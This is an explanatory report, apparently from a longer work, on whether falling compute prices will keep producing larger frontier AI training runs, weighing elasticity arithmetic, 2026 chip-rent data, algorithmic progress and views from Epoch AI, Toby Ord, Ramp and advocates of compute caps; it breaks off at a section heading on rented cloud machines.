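# What could stop cheaper computing from producing larger frontier AI training runs

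## What the rebound is and what would count as breaking it

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, gets its abilities from training. A computer adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts text well (pre-training), then adjusts them further based on how the model scores on tasks (reinforcement learning). One continuous effort is called a training run. Training runs for the most advanced models, called frontier models, take an enormous amount of arithmetic on many thousands of specialised chips.

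Computing has been getting cheaper for decades. So far, AI developers have put the savings, along with a great deal of new money, into larger training runs instead of keeping the savings and training models of the same size. Economists use the term "rebound" for the extra use of a resource that follows when it becomes cheaper or more efficient to use. People who study AI disagree about how long this rebound will last. It could end if bigger models stop repaying their cost, training data runs short, or investors tire of paying. It could also end if customers' use of existing models takes up chips that would otherwise train new ones, or if governments or developers limit the size of runs.

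### Counting a training run

The size of a run is the number of FLOP it uses, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on real-valued numbers. As a rule of thumb, pre-training an ordinary language model takes about six FLOP per parameter per token (a word or a piece of one), two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 33 trillion tokens therefore uses 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) FLOP, or about 10^26. Some writers instead count in petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a whole day. The investment firm BOND puts this at about 8.64 × 10^19 operations, so a run of 10^26 FLOP is nearly 1.2 million petaFLOP/s-days.

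One can also start from the hardware, which gives the cost as well. An Nvidia H200 running at 40% of its peak speed delivers roughly 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. Renting the chips costs about $280 million at $4 per chip-hour and about $490 million at $7. BeInCrypto's *Nvidia’s Most Important Rental Chip Just Got 40% Cheaper* reports that the H200's rent fell from $7 to $4 within three weeks in May 2026.

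The price of compute here means dollars per FLOP actually delivered, whether the developer buys or rents the chips. At $4 an hour, the chip in this example delivers about 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar.

### Rebound and elasticity

The idea of rebound comes from *The Coal Question* (1865), in which the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal even though better steam engines got more work out of each ton. He thought it was a mistake to equate economical use with lower consumption: "The very contrary is the truth." This is known as Jevons's paradox. *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025), from the Kent Clark Center, an economics research centre at the University of Chicago, notes that the paradox holds only where demand responds strongly to price.

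Price elasticity is the measure of that response. It is the percentage rise in the quantity people buy for each one per cent fall in price. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, a paper on the electricity that Bitcoin mining consumes, write it as

elasticity = −(P / Q) × (dQ / dP)

where P is the price, Q the quantity at that price, and dQ/dP the slope of the demand curve. The minus sign makes the number positive, since people normally buy more when the price falls. Below one, demand is inelastic: an efficiency gain lowers the use of the resource, though by less than one would naively expect, and economists speak of a partial rebound. Above one, demand is elastic and total use rises. That is Jevons's case, which the literature calls backfire.

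For Jevons, the resource was coal and the useful output was the engine's work. In AI, when chips get cheaper, the resource a developer saves is money and the output is FLOP. The counterpart of Britain burning more coal is therefore a developer spending *more* on its largest run because each FLOP costs less. An increase in the run's FLOP alone is a much weaker result, and any elasticity above zero will produce it.

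The rebound could break partially or fully. In a partial break, the elasticity is below one, so the largest run still grows as compute gets cheaper, but spending on it falls. In a full break, the elasticity is near zero, so the largest run stays about the same size even as compute gets cheaper.

Suppose the price of compute halves from the level at which the 10^26 FLOP run costs $280 million. The one-per-cent definition works only for small changes, but compounding it gives the result for a halving. The new quantity is the old quantity times (old price / new price)^elasticity.

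| Price elasticity | New size of the run | New spending on it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 FLOP | $140 million | Full break |
| 0.5 | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP | about $200 million | Partial break |
| 1 | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $280 million | Run doubles, spending stays flat |
| 2 | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | $560 million | Run quadruples, spending doubles |

The row for an elasticity of one describes a developer with a fixed budget, whose runs grow exactly as fast as compute gets cheaper. A cap on spending therefore slows the growth of runs, perhaps by a lot, but doesn't break the rebound in either sense, because even a partial break requires spending to fall.

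Elasticity can also change as the price falls. One example in Hull and Sattath is a straight-line demand curve on which quantity equals 1 + 3 × (1 − price), with price and quantity both starting at one. The elasticity starts at 3 and shrinks as the price falls, reaching exactly one at two-thirds of the original price. Any further price cut reduces total spending, even though the demand curve has not changed. If demand for training looks at all like this, the rebound could end without a shock, and an elasticity from past years would be a poor guide to later ones.

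### The identity behind the argument

A single piece of accounting ties the proposed causes together:

size of largest run = total compute budget × share given to that run / price of compute

The budget is in dollars, the share is a fraction of the budget, and the price is in dollars per FLOP. A developer that spends $2.8 billion on compute and uses a tenth of it for one run gets a run of 10^26 FLOP at the price in the example above.

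If investors withdraw or revenue disappoints, the budget shrinks. A shift towards inference (running a trained model, for customers or in the developer's own work) reduces the share of the budget left for training released models. Spending more on experiments that never become a released model has the same effect. A shortage of chips can keep the price of computing from falling. That would not count as breaking the rebound, because a rebound is a response to a fall in price.

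Other causes change whether the developer wants a larger run. If returns to scale weaken or good data run short, a developer with plenty of money may still decline the larger run, and the accounts then show a smaller share or a smaller budget. A compute cap is a legal rule that forbids runs above a stated number of FLOP. Once the cap binds, cheaper compute cannot increase the size of the largest lawful run, so the elasticity is zero. A compute threshold, above which duties such as reporting begin, does not forbid larger runs, though a developer may choose to stay below it.

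The identity is true by definition, so it cannot show which cause is responsible. Its terms also affect one another. Cheaper compute may bring in customers whose payments enlarge the budget, but serving them takes chips, which reduces the share left for training. For the same reason, dividing the past growth of runs by the fall in price does not give a reliable elasticity. Runs have grown much faster than the fall in price alone would allow, but budgets also rose because investors came to expect more from AI, and that might have happened even at constant prices.

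The identity separates three quantities that people tend to conflate: the size of the largest run, the money spent on it, and the developer's total use of computing. Suppose the price of compute halves, the developer's budget stays at $2.8 billion, and the share for the largest run drops from 10% to 5%. The largest run stays at 10^26 FLOP, and spending on it halves to $140 million. The developer's total use of computing doubles, from 10^27 FLOP to 2 × 10^27. An observer of the chip market would see a rebound, even though the rebound in the largest run had been fully broken because the run did not grow.

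### Whether compute has become cheaper

Computing has clearly become cheaper over the past decade or more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of AI chips and models, studied 470 graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI training) released between 2006 and 2021. It found that the speed a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years. Its newer series covers 24 chips and weights each by what buyers spent on it, so it tracks the market more closely. In that series, performance per dollar rose about 49% a year after inflation from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, and the price of a given amount of performance falls by a third each year.

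Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then by close to 100% a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the older Hopper generation. Over a longer period, the average is also 49% a year. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so performance per dollar rose about 37-fold in nine years.

These figures use theoretical peak speed and the price of the chip alone. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a long series built on Epoch's data, likewise leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. Epoch values Google's and Amazon's own chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, which makes the chips look like better value. Epoch also multiplies each chip's operations by the number of bits in the numbers it handles, which removes the gain from using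 lower-precision numbers. The figures therefore understate the FLOP per dollar available to a developer that can train at lower precision.

In a shortage, the cost of a run should also be measured by chip rents rather than purchase prices, because a developer that uses its own chips gives up the rent it could have charged for them. In 2026 rents rose, departing from the long-run trend. *What Nvidia’s CFO Just Revealed About GPU Demand* (Duprey, 2026) reported in May that, according to Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, rents had risen 20% that year for the H100 and 15% for the still older A100, although ageing chips ordinarily lose value. In November Kress, by then also interim chief executive, told investors that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, and that rents for the newer B300 had risen more than 60% since its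 introduction, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

Nvidia benefits from this account, but other sources support it. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* reports that GPU rents rose 20% to 70% over a year. The research firm SemiAnalysis described a seller's market in which few neoclouds (smaller, specialist cloud companies) still offered one-year rentals, and some wanted the entire contract paid in advance. On Epoch's trend, a 60% rise in rent for the same chip cancels about fourteen months of progress.

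Rents then fell. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply, and the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews relayed the details in *AI算力市場變天？*. An executive at a company that sells inference said that rents on multi-year leases for some of the most advanced chips had dropped 30% to 40% in a few weeks. Eugene Cheah, who runs Featherless AI, had just agreed to three- to five-year leases on Blackwell chips at up to 20% below October's average. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter, says SpaceX, which now rents out many AI chips, cut its Blackwell rent from $15.50 to about $11.

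In the best-dated series, from the price tracker Ornn, the on-demand rent of one chip, the B200, fell only 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. The larger numbers come from individual deals and asking prices. By 3 December, the main index compilers considered rents fairly stable, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in 聯合新聞網's *周末鬼故事多一則？*. However, their data come mostly from neoclouds and include little from the largest cloud companies, which dominate demand. Interfax's *Платts начнет публиковать индикаторы стоимости вычислительных мощностей для ИИ* describes a similar limitation in the daily GPU prices that the commodity-price agency Platts launched on 4 December, which cover spot rentals although the great majority of deals are private. Spot prices are also volatile. The H200's spot price fell 40% in May, the same month that Kress reported rising rents.

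A firm renting the same chip probably paid more per FLOP for most of 2026 than it had a year before, and the autumn price fall has probably undone only part of the rise. Outsiders can't say with much confidence what frontier developers pay for computing under long private contracts or on their own chips. If the largest training run didn't grow in 2026, that would be weak evidence of a break in the rebound, because many buyers had no price fall to respond to.

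The price of tokens, which customers pay AI companies to use a finished model, is separate from the price of computing. Kress put the fall in token prices since May at nearly 60%, while GPU rents were rising. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the drop to cheaper open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which makes a FLOP cheaper for a developer planning a training run.

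### Better methods as a hidden price cut

Developers also find better methods that reach the same capability with fewer FLOP, which is called algorithmic progress. Effective compute is FLOP multiplied by the gain from such progress since some base year. If methods double in efficiency, a run of 10^26 FLOP does what used to take 2 × 10^26. For a developer who cares only about the finished model, this is as good as halving the price of a FLOP. But the price itself has not changed, because chips cost the same and perform as many operations per second as before.

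Estimates of the rate differ widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the FLOP needed for a given level of text prediction halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to fourteen months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and other colleagues, December 2025) put test scores on a common scale and estimated a higher but broadly consistent rate. In the same month, Aaron Scher of the MIRI Technical Governance Team, a policy research group, argued that the rate might be as high as 60 times a year.

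Scher's number is for matching a capability that another model already has. Developers who are catching up can copy known methods and train on the output of stronger models. Whoever is training the largest run can do much less of that, so the lower estimates are probably more accurate for the rebound at the frontier. Other figures cover the cost of inference rather than training. 龙 reports in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场* that Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, put the fall in the cost of running a model of equal quality at about 60-fold a year and credited most of the efficiency gains of the past three years to the models themselves.

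A cheaper FLOP and a better method can change the size of a run in different directions. Suppose developers want only effective compute. When the price of a FLOP halves, the run grows by a factor of 2 to the power of the elasticity, as in the table. When methods double in efficiency, demand for effective compute grows by that same factor, but each FLOP now provides twice as much effective compute, so the number of FLOP changes by a factor of 2 to the power of (elasticity − 1). The run then doubles if the elasticity is 2, stays the same size if it is 1, and shrinks by 29% if it is 0.5.

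At recent rates, better chips (1.49 times a year) and better methods (2.8 times a year) together make effective compute about 4.2 times cheaper each year. If budgets responded only to this fall in price, the elasticity would have to be about 0.7 for the largest run to stay the same size in FLOP. At 0.5, the run would shrink by more than a quarter each year and its cost would halve, while its effective compute doubled. A regulator who counted FLOP would therefore see the largest run shrink even as the models improved.

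## The main views on whether the rebound will last

People who disagree about the rebound are often talking about different quantities, so two forecasts that seem to conflict can both be right. Investors mostly argue about what customers will spend on AI, economists about computing's share of the economy, and people who study training about the size of the largest run.

### Cheaper AI could take over more paid work

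The argument that the rebound will last became prominent in January 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model. DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which matched or beat Meta's widely used Llama 3 405B despite being trained with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models. Many commentators concluded that developers would need fewer chips, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a single session, as the news site Freedom Bunker (2026) recounts. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, instead predicted that AI's use would skyrocket as it became more efficient and accessible. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" he wrote, in a post that *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons' Paradox in AI Labor Markets?* (Narayanan and Pace, 2025) quotes in full.

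People usually use more of something when its price falls. In an essay soon afterwards, Epoch AI argued for the stronger claim that *spending* on compute would also rise, both after adjusting for inflation and as a share of the economy.

The size of the rebound varies widely between markets. Most studies of energy markets today find a rebound too weak to raise total consumption. More efficient use of water has often led people to use more of it, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly saved drivers money. For AI, Epoch focuses on the elasticity of substitution rather than the analogy with coal. This elasticity measures how readily buyers replace one good with another when their relative prices change. If it is above one, AI is a "gross substitute" for other goods and a fall in its price raises AI's share of total spending, while if it is below one, AI is a "gross complement" and its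 share falls.

Suppose the price of AI falls for a law firm that uses both lawyers and AI. If the AI can draft a contract alone, the firm gives it work that it used to pay lawyers to do, and its AI bill goes up. If the AI only helps a lawyer draft, the number of lawyers limits how much AI the firm can use, and the bill goes down.

Epoch treats a better training method as a price cut that can raise spending in two ways. The first is the performance effect. Researchers have found that models improve fairly predictably with more compute, a regularity known as a scaling law. A better method raises the performance that a developer can expect from a run of any given size, including sizes nobody has tried. This makes a very large run a more attractive investment, provided the method still helps at the largest scale. Epoch thinks this is true of the main innovations in V3, which include a more compact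 way to store what the model has read and a way to spread work evenly over the model's specialised parts. The second is the access effect, in which more developers can reach a level of performance that somebody else has already reached. Distillation, which means training a small model on a larger model's output, mostly has this second effect.

The other is the substitution effect. When AI services become cheaper and better, customers can afford more of them, and customers who replace human labour with AI spend more on these services in total despite the lower price.

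Only the performance effect directly affects the size of the largest training run. The substitution effect brings in revenue, which a developer may or may not spend on a larger run.

Epoch's evidence is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while methods were improving quickly. This refutes the idea that better methods *always* reduce spending, but investors' growing optimism could also explain the increase.

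Epoch also concedes that the result could reverse, as it did for ordinary computing, whose share of the economy fell after 2000. It gives the example of mobile phones. Spending grew quickly while people were buying their first phone, but a second adds little because nobody uses two at once. Demand for AI could level off similarly once nearly everyone has a good model for routine tasks. A method that halved the compute per answer would then mostly reduce total computation. Epoch accepts that anyone who expects AI to stall at roughly the level of existing chatbots should expect efficiency to lower spending.

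It expects otherwise because AI might automate labour on a large scale. Wages and other pay make up about 60% of US output, and spending on all computing hardware about 0.6%. If AI could do every job people do, businesses would have reason to spend up to roughly as much on compute as they now spend on workers. That would be a hundredfold increase, before counting any economic growth.

The hundredfold figure describes what businesses might be willing to pay, but competition between AI companies could push the price of an AI worker far below the human wage. The figure also covers all compute, most of which might go to running models. If total spending rose a hundredfold while the largest training run's share fell from 10% to 1%, spending on that run would rise only tenfold.

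Narayanan and Pace put the substitution argument into a small model. Buyers choose between AI-made and human-made versions of a good, and

AI's share of spending = 1 / (1 + p^(s − 1))

where p is the price of the AI version relative to the human one, and s is the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the AI version costs 1% of the human one. If s is 2, AI takes 99% of spending. If s is 1 it takes half, and if s is 0.5 it takes only 9%. A very low price is not enough to capture the market when the AI is a poor replacement for a person. In the model, s rises with the logarithm of compute, so more capable AI is what eventually produces Jevons's case.

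The same model also shows how that case ends. The price elasticity of demand for AI works out as

price elasticity = s − (s − 1) × AI's share of spending

With s at 2, the elasticity is close to 2 when AI has a tiny share of the market, 1.5 when it has half, and 1 when it has all of it. At that point no human work remains to replace, and further price cuts don't change spending. But Narayanan and Pace hold the size of the market fixed, and they say general economic growth could keep the paradox going.

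New kinds of work could do the same. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, expects the vast majority of future tokens to be used for things workers don't do today. His examples include software projects nobody would have started and contracts nobody would have reviewed (quoted in Willison, 2025).

A developer also needs a reason to build a *larger* model rather than sell more of the existing one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered one in 2025, in remarks that Narayanan and Pace also quote. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources spent on it, and that the value of steadily increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". If intelligence grows this way, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of it, so a developer can keep scaling up indefinitely only if each increase makes the model about ten times as valuable.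 If value is also super-exponential, the factor by which it rises grows with each increase and would eventually pass ten, so larger runs would keep repaying their cost.

Altman gave no measurement of that multiplier. A participant in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, described a calculation that points the other way. METR, a research organisation, rates models by how long the tasks they can do would take a person. If people earn a constant hourly wage, a model that can do tasks twice as long is worth twice as much, so it justifies at most twice the compute. The participant thought this was too simple to be right, but could not say how value rises with capability.

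By November 2026, supporters of this view were pointing to orders for chips. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Sees Biggest Fall In 22 Months* reports that cloud companies' unfilled orders had reached $2.5 trillion, up from $2 trillion three months before. Nvidia's own commitments to suppliers had more than tripled in two quarters, to $390 billion. Colette Kress of Nvidia called the combination of cheaper tokens, faster-growing use and rising chip rents "a powerful flywheel". The investment analyst Beth Kindig saw the slowdown that worried shareholders as a pause between chip generations. Orders on this scale show that cloud companies expect demand to keep rising, but they are weaker evidence of what final customers will pay, which is the point sceptics dispute.

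### Customers may not need a smarter model

Ramp, a corporate card company, can see what tens of thousands of American businesses spend on AI. In an interview released on 18 November 2026, its co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, told Garry Tan of Y Combinator that "Jevons paradox broke" over the previous two months. AI had kept getting cheaper, but customers' spending on it had almost stopped growing.

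Glyman's explanation, as Freedom Bunker reports it, is that the value of a better model depends on what the job requires. If a job requires an IQ of 120, each improvement in the model from 70 to 90 to 115 is worth a great deal to the employer, because it brings the model closer to being able to do the job. Going from 120 to 150 is worth little. Glyman suggested that accounting might be such a job.

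He described Ramp's own purchases in the same way. The company's internal AI system steers employees towards suitable models by default, because perhaps most of the money going to frontier models could go to simpler ones. For background coding, Ramp would happily wait 10% longer to pay half the price.

In this argument, the demand for quality saturates. A firm that needs a model with an IQ of 120 for its accounting may still buy far more tokens as they get cheaper, so the total use of computing can keep growing. But developers train larger models mainly to get better ones, and they recover the cost by charging more for the best model. If customers stop paying extra for it, developers have less reason to do the next larger run, even while the chips stay busy. Glyman was talking about corporate spending, but his reasoning matters at least as much for training.

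Other people at Ramp partly support this view. Ara Kharazian, its lead economist, doubts that every industry will ever spend as much as the heaviest users. Technology and finance firms want agents that write software, but a medical office or a car dealership may not need anything so expensive, according to UA.News' *AI token spending rose 1.5% in August–September*. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) says that customer service is one of the few areas where spending is growing, and that this work suits cheap, fast models better than the most capable ones.

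However, Kharazian attributes the slowdown mainly to price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic, since the volume of tokens kept rising. A price war can hold down spending for a while even if customers still want smarter models. Ramp's data therefore fit Glyman's explanation but do little to confirm it. Glyman also has a financial interest in cheap models, since his company buys tokens and doesn't sell them.

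Tan thought instead that models were improving faster than society could absorb them. On this view, demand was only delayed and would return as people learned to use what already exists. Glyman's account of his company, Ramp, fits this view. About 1% of Ramp's staff were using 80% of its tokens, and the company stopped hiring for a quarter so that everyone else could learn the tools.

Glyman avoided calling the change permanent. "Maybe new model families can go and break that again," he said, adding that the market might be at a local maximum. This follows from his argument that jobs need different levels of ability, since a smarter model is worth paying for if enough valuable jobs are just beyond what the present one can do. Epoch thinks they are, because the next step could be a system that fully replaces a remote worker. Glyman thinks many of the jobs businesses currently buy AI for need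 less ability than that.

The usual answer to Glyman is that agents will restore demand. An agent is a model that carries out a long task on its own, and in principle it can work day and night, so usage might grow fast enough to outweigh any price cut. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that Ramp's economists looked for such work in companies' weekend usage and found no sign of it, although OpenRouter, which routes developers' requests to many models, already counts more tokens from agents than from people. Both findings can be true if employees start agents during the working week and the agents finish before the weekend. Even if agents do restore demand, they answer Glyman's objection only if their work requires the best model, because agents doing routine tasks on a cheap model would fill data centres without giving anyone a reason to train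 a larger one.

### Usage can grow while income does not

Some people accept that customers will use far more AI and still expect the money to run out. Revenue is price times volume, as *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) points out, and the price is falling. Google processed 330 times as many tokens in May 2026 as two years earlier, but that number alone doesn't measure income.

Dubach gives the example of a bank whose head of operations has $2 million approved for AI to review contracts. When the supplier cuts its price tenfold, the bank reviews ten times as many contracts for the same $2 million. To spend more, the head of operations would have to persuade the finance chief that the product deserves a bigger budget because it got cheaper.

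The best-known precedent is fibre-optic cable. Between 1996 and 2001, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay about half a trillion dollars' worth of it. Over the same years, a technique called DWDM, which sends many wavelengths of light down one fibre, multiplied the capacity of existing cable by ten to a hundred. Internet traffic kept growing through the crash that followed, but capacity grew faster than income, and shareholders lost more than $2 trillion. Divergent Compute's newsletter essay *Jevons or DWDM?* (2026) argues that Jevons's paradox is about usage, and that growth in usage doesn't ensure companies earn enough to repay their debts.

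Divergent Compute proposes testing whether AI revenue grows faster than the computing capacity a dollar buys. This test is stricter than necessary. A company that spends the same amount on chips each year and gets twice the capacity can halve its price per token and still cover its costs if it sells all of that capacity. Whoever financed older chips faces a more serious danger, because those chips cost more per unit of capacity but have to compete with new chips at the lower price.

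Costs can also grow with usage. In ordinary software, one more customer costs almost nothing to serve, so most of that customer's payment is profit. *The paradox eating AI's profits* (Baab, 2025) reports the analyst Dave Friedman's argument that AI start-ups only look like software companies, because growing demand uses up their efficiency gains. SpaceX's Grok Bot, which sells "AI teammates" that each have their own cloud computer, had this problem in November 2026. As users exhausted their weekly allowances days early, Elon Musk wrote that the cost of serving them was "unsustainably high relative to revenue", according to Freedom Bunker.

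Dubach cites MIT researchers who found that the price of reaching a fixed test score falls five- to tenfold a year, while the cost of running frontier models on tests rises three- to eighteenfold. Frontier models cost more to run because each generation is larger and reasons for longer. The developer of the best model therefore has to keep paying for a more expensive product to replace one that is quickly losing its value. Dubach also reports that frontier developers still collect most of what companies spend on using AI, which is evidence against the idea that customers have already stopped caring about quality.

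Flat revenue would not end the rebound by itself, because a fixed budget buys more computing as chips get cheaper. Funding would have to fall. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on compute, with $6 billion coming from customers and $4 billion from investors. If both amounts and the share spent on the largest run stay the same, that run grows by 49% a year on the recent trend in performance per dollar. If the investors stop contributing, the budget falls by 40%, and the run is about a tenth smaller even after a year of cheaper chips. OpenAI and Anthropic were both still making operating losses in late 2026, so losing investor funding is a real possibility for them.

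Such a break might also be temporary. After a crash, unsold chips become very cheap, and a surviving developer could afford a large run on a modest budget. When investors withdraw, demand for computing falls at every price, but its price elasticity could be as high as before.

Dubach gives two reasons why the money might still arrive. When tokens are nearly free, developers build agents that call a model hundreds of times per task, so demand could grow faster than the price falls. AI companies are also trying to charge for finished work instead of tokens, which would let them draw on money now spent on labour. At Dubach's bank, the head of operations would then pay for AI from the wage budget of the people who review contracts, instead of asking for a bigger software budget. Epoch's hundredfold estimate depends on the same change.

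### Computing can grow while the largest run does not

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argues in detail that compute will increasingly go into running models instead of training bigger ones. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), he argues that the yearly growth of training runs may have been temporary, though regulators and forecasters have treated it as permanent. The compute used in pre-training grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. By October 2025 the rate seemed lower, though Ord could not say by how much. Developers who built models much larger than GPT-4 had reportedly got only modest gains in usefulness, possibly because good training text was running short.

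Developers had also found that they could use compute to let a model think for longer before it answers. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024, it showed that accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computing per question. Ord cites an estimate that ten times as much inference on a task helps about as much as three to ten times as much pre-training, although the gains often level off after a few more tenfold increases.

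A developer pays for a training run once and can spread the cost over every customer, but it pays for longer thinking every time somebody asks a question. If each answer takes a hundred times as much inference, the same chips can serve only a hundredth as many tasks at once, so serving customers takes a growing part of the compute budget. Longer thinking also changes what companies build, since inference doesn't need the single huge data centre that a large pre-training run does.

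Ord doesn't expect reinforcement learning to replace pre-training as a reason for ever-larger training runs. In *How well does RL scale?* (2025), Ord concludes that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to use longer reasoning, which shifts the cost back to inference. Epoch AI responds in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the cost of reaching any level of capability falls fast, so the inference burden may not last, and that Ord had little data on how reinforcement learning scales.

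Ord's forecast is milder than a complete stop in the growth of the largest training runs. In a forum thread in February 2026, he estimated that developers could increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched pre-training in size, and that they had enough compute for roughly another tenfold increase after that. He expected a noticeable slowdown from 2027 onwards, with increases in compute perhaps half as important to AI progress as people had assumed.

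Heavy use of AI could, however, favour larger training runs. Suppose a model took 10^26 FLOP to train and its customers use only 10^25 FLOP over its lifetime. Thinking ten times longer adds 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is less than the 2 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^26 that pre-training would add for the same improvement. Now suppose that customers use 10^27 FLOP. Thinking ten times longer then adds 9 × 10^27. A tenfold larger training run adds 9 × 10^26, and if the resulting model has about three times as many parameters, running it adds another 2 × 10^27. The larger run now adds only about a third as much compute as longer thinking. Ord would answer that a developer can use a thousand times more inference compute on a hard mathematics problem and no extra on an easy question, while a larger model takes more compute to run on everything.

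Compute spent on inference could also contribute to training if a developer lets a model think at length, trains a successor on the results, and repeats the process with the successor. Ord takes this possibility seriously and says it could revive pre-training. An observer might miss some of this compute if the developer generated the data before the official training run began.

Smaller runs and experiments also use compute that could go to the largest runs. Epoch's access effect implies that each improvement in methods lets more developers train a model to a given level of performance. Glyman expects thousands of specialised firms, rather than one dominant developer, to capture the value of AI, and some of those firms may train their own models. Within a frontier developer, better methods can raise the effective compute of every later run, so chips may be more useful for experiments that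 look for such methods than for a single very large run.

### Some people want to limit computing on purpose

Many of those who want limits agree with Nadella that cheaper computing will increase demand for it, and they want limits for that reason.

Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) make the environmental case in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*. Between 2010 and 2018, computing in data centres grew by 550% while their electricity use grew by only about 6%. Wiesner and colleagues say this happened because engineers kept improving the equipment and because each new product, such as video streaming, eventually reached most of the people who wanted it.

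Wiesner and colleagues think that neither efficiency gains nor a limited supply of text will hold down the energy use of models that reason. Hardware is approaching physical limits, and the largest data centres already use only about 10% more electricity than their computers need, leaving little overhead to cut. Models that learn from their own scored attempts don't depend on a fixed stock of human text, so developers can keep improving performance by adding compute. Even if hardware became 10 times more efficient and software 1,000 times, Wiesner and colleagues expect that developers would put the gains into deeper reasoning and wider use. They conclude that voluntary efficiency can't reduce the environmental damage, and propose caps on the use of energy or compute, and taxes that make users pay for the harm they cause.

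The weak step is the claim that demand is practically unbounded. A model may be able to use more compute without anyone being willing to pay for it, and Glyman's customers are an example. But finite demand would still support the case for a cap if it grew faster than the environment can bear.

An energy cap might not stop the largest run from growing, either. If chips performed twice as many operations per unit of electricity, a developer could double its largest run within the same energy allowance. It could also use more of the allowance for that run and less for serving customers. A compute cap directly limits the size of a run, and people usually want one for safety reasons.

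That argument starts from the fact that larger runs have tended to produce more capable models. Ord explains that worrying capabilities are likely to emerge in the most capable ones. Governments can therefore treat the size of a run as a rough, measurable sign of danger, and existing laws use it to trigger duties such as reporting. Someone who thinks reporting is not enough, because nobody yet knows how to control what a much larger run might produce, has a reason to forbid the run.

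Others might prefer a slower pace to a permanent limit, because the extra time would be useful. Ord argues that if the first AI systems to match human workers were very expensive to run, policymakers and safety researchers could study them before they transformed the economy. A deliberate slowdown would also aim to give them that time.

Ord's own analysis also raises a problem for compute caps. If developers can get more out of a model by letting it think for longer after training, a cap on training compute addresses only part of the danger. Better methods weaken the cap too, because a training run within it produces a more capable model every year.

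A government cap differs from the other ways the rebound could end because developers might still want the larger run and have the money for it. If the government lifted the cap, growth could resume at once.

### What each view predicts

The table below compares what each view predicts if chipmakers keep improving the performance they can offer per dollar. In the table, a "large run" is any training run above a fixed size, such as 10^26 FLOP.

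Prices are the least reliable guide to which view is right. A rise in compute rents like that of 2026 would fit both a lasting rebound and a shift towards serving customers. A sudden glut of computing would fit either saturated demand or a loss of funding, and only customers' behaviour would distinguish the two. If demand is saturated, customers decline to pay more for the best model, while in a funding crisis they may still want it but nobody will finance the training run.

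A shift of compute to other uses can also look like a compute cap, because in both cases total spending may rise while the largest training run stays flat. Under a cap, however, several developers' runs should cluster just below the legal limit.

| View | Price of compute | Total spending on compute | Largest run | Number of large runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rebound lasts | Falls over the long term, with rises during shortages | Rises | Grows, and costs more each time | Rises |
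| Demand for quality saturates | Falls, and faster if chips go unsold | Slows, then may fall | Grows slowly or not at all, and costs less | Rises as large runs get cheaper, then levels off |
| Money gives out | Falls sharply after a glut | Falls, even if usage rises | Stalls or shrinks, and may recover later | Falls as weaker developers drop out |
| Compute goes to other uses | Falls slowly, because customers compete for chips | Rises | Grows slowly or not at all | Rises |
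| A compute cap binds | Falls | May still rise, through inference and smaller runs | Stops at the cap | Rises, with many just below the cap |
| An energy cap or tax binds | Rises for users under a tax | Depends on how strict the limit is | Slows, but can grow as chips use less energy | Probably falls relative to no limit |

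## How buyers of computing have responded to lower prices

Much of this disagreement is about the price elasticity of demand for training runs, which nobody seems to have measured. For their paper on Bitcoin, Hull and Sattath looked for an estimate of the elasticity for matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that takes up most of an AI chip's time, and found none. The nearest substitutes are studies of demand for rented cloud machines and for the tokens AI companies sell.

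Demand for computing can rise for reasons other than price, so the effect of lower prices is hard to isolate, as it is with the past growth of training runs. The economist Gregory Chow faced this problem in 1967 when he studied American demand for computers. Businesses were still learning how to use computers and would have bought more even if prices had stayed the same.

### Rented cloud machines

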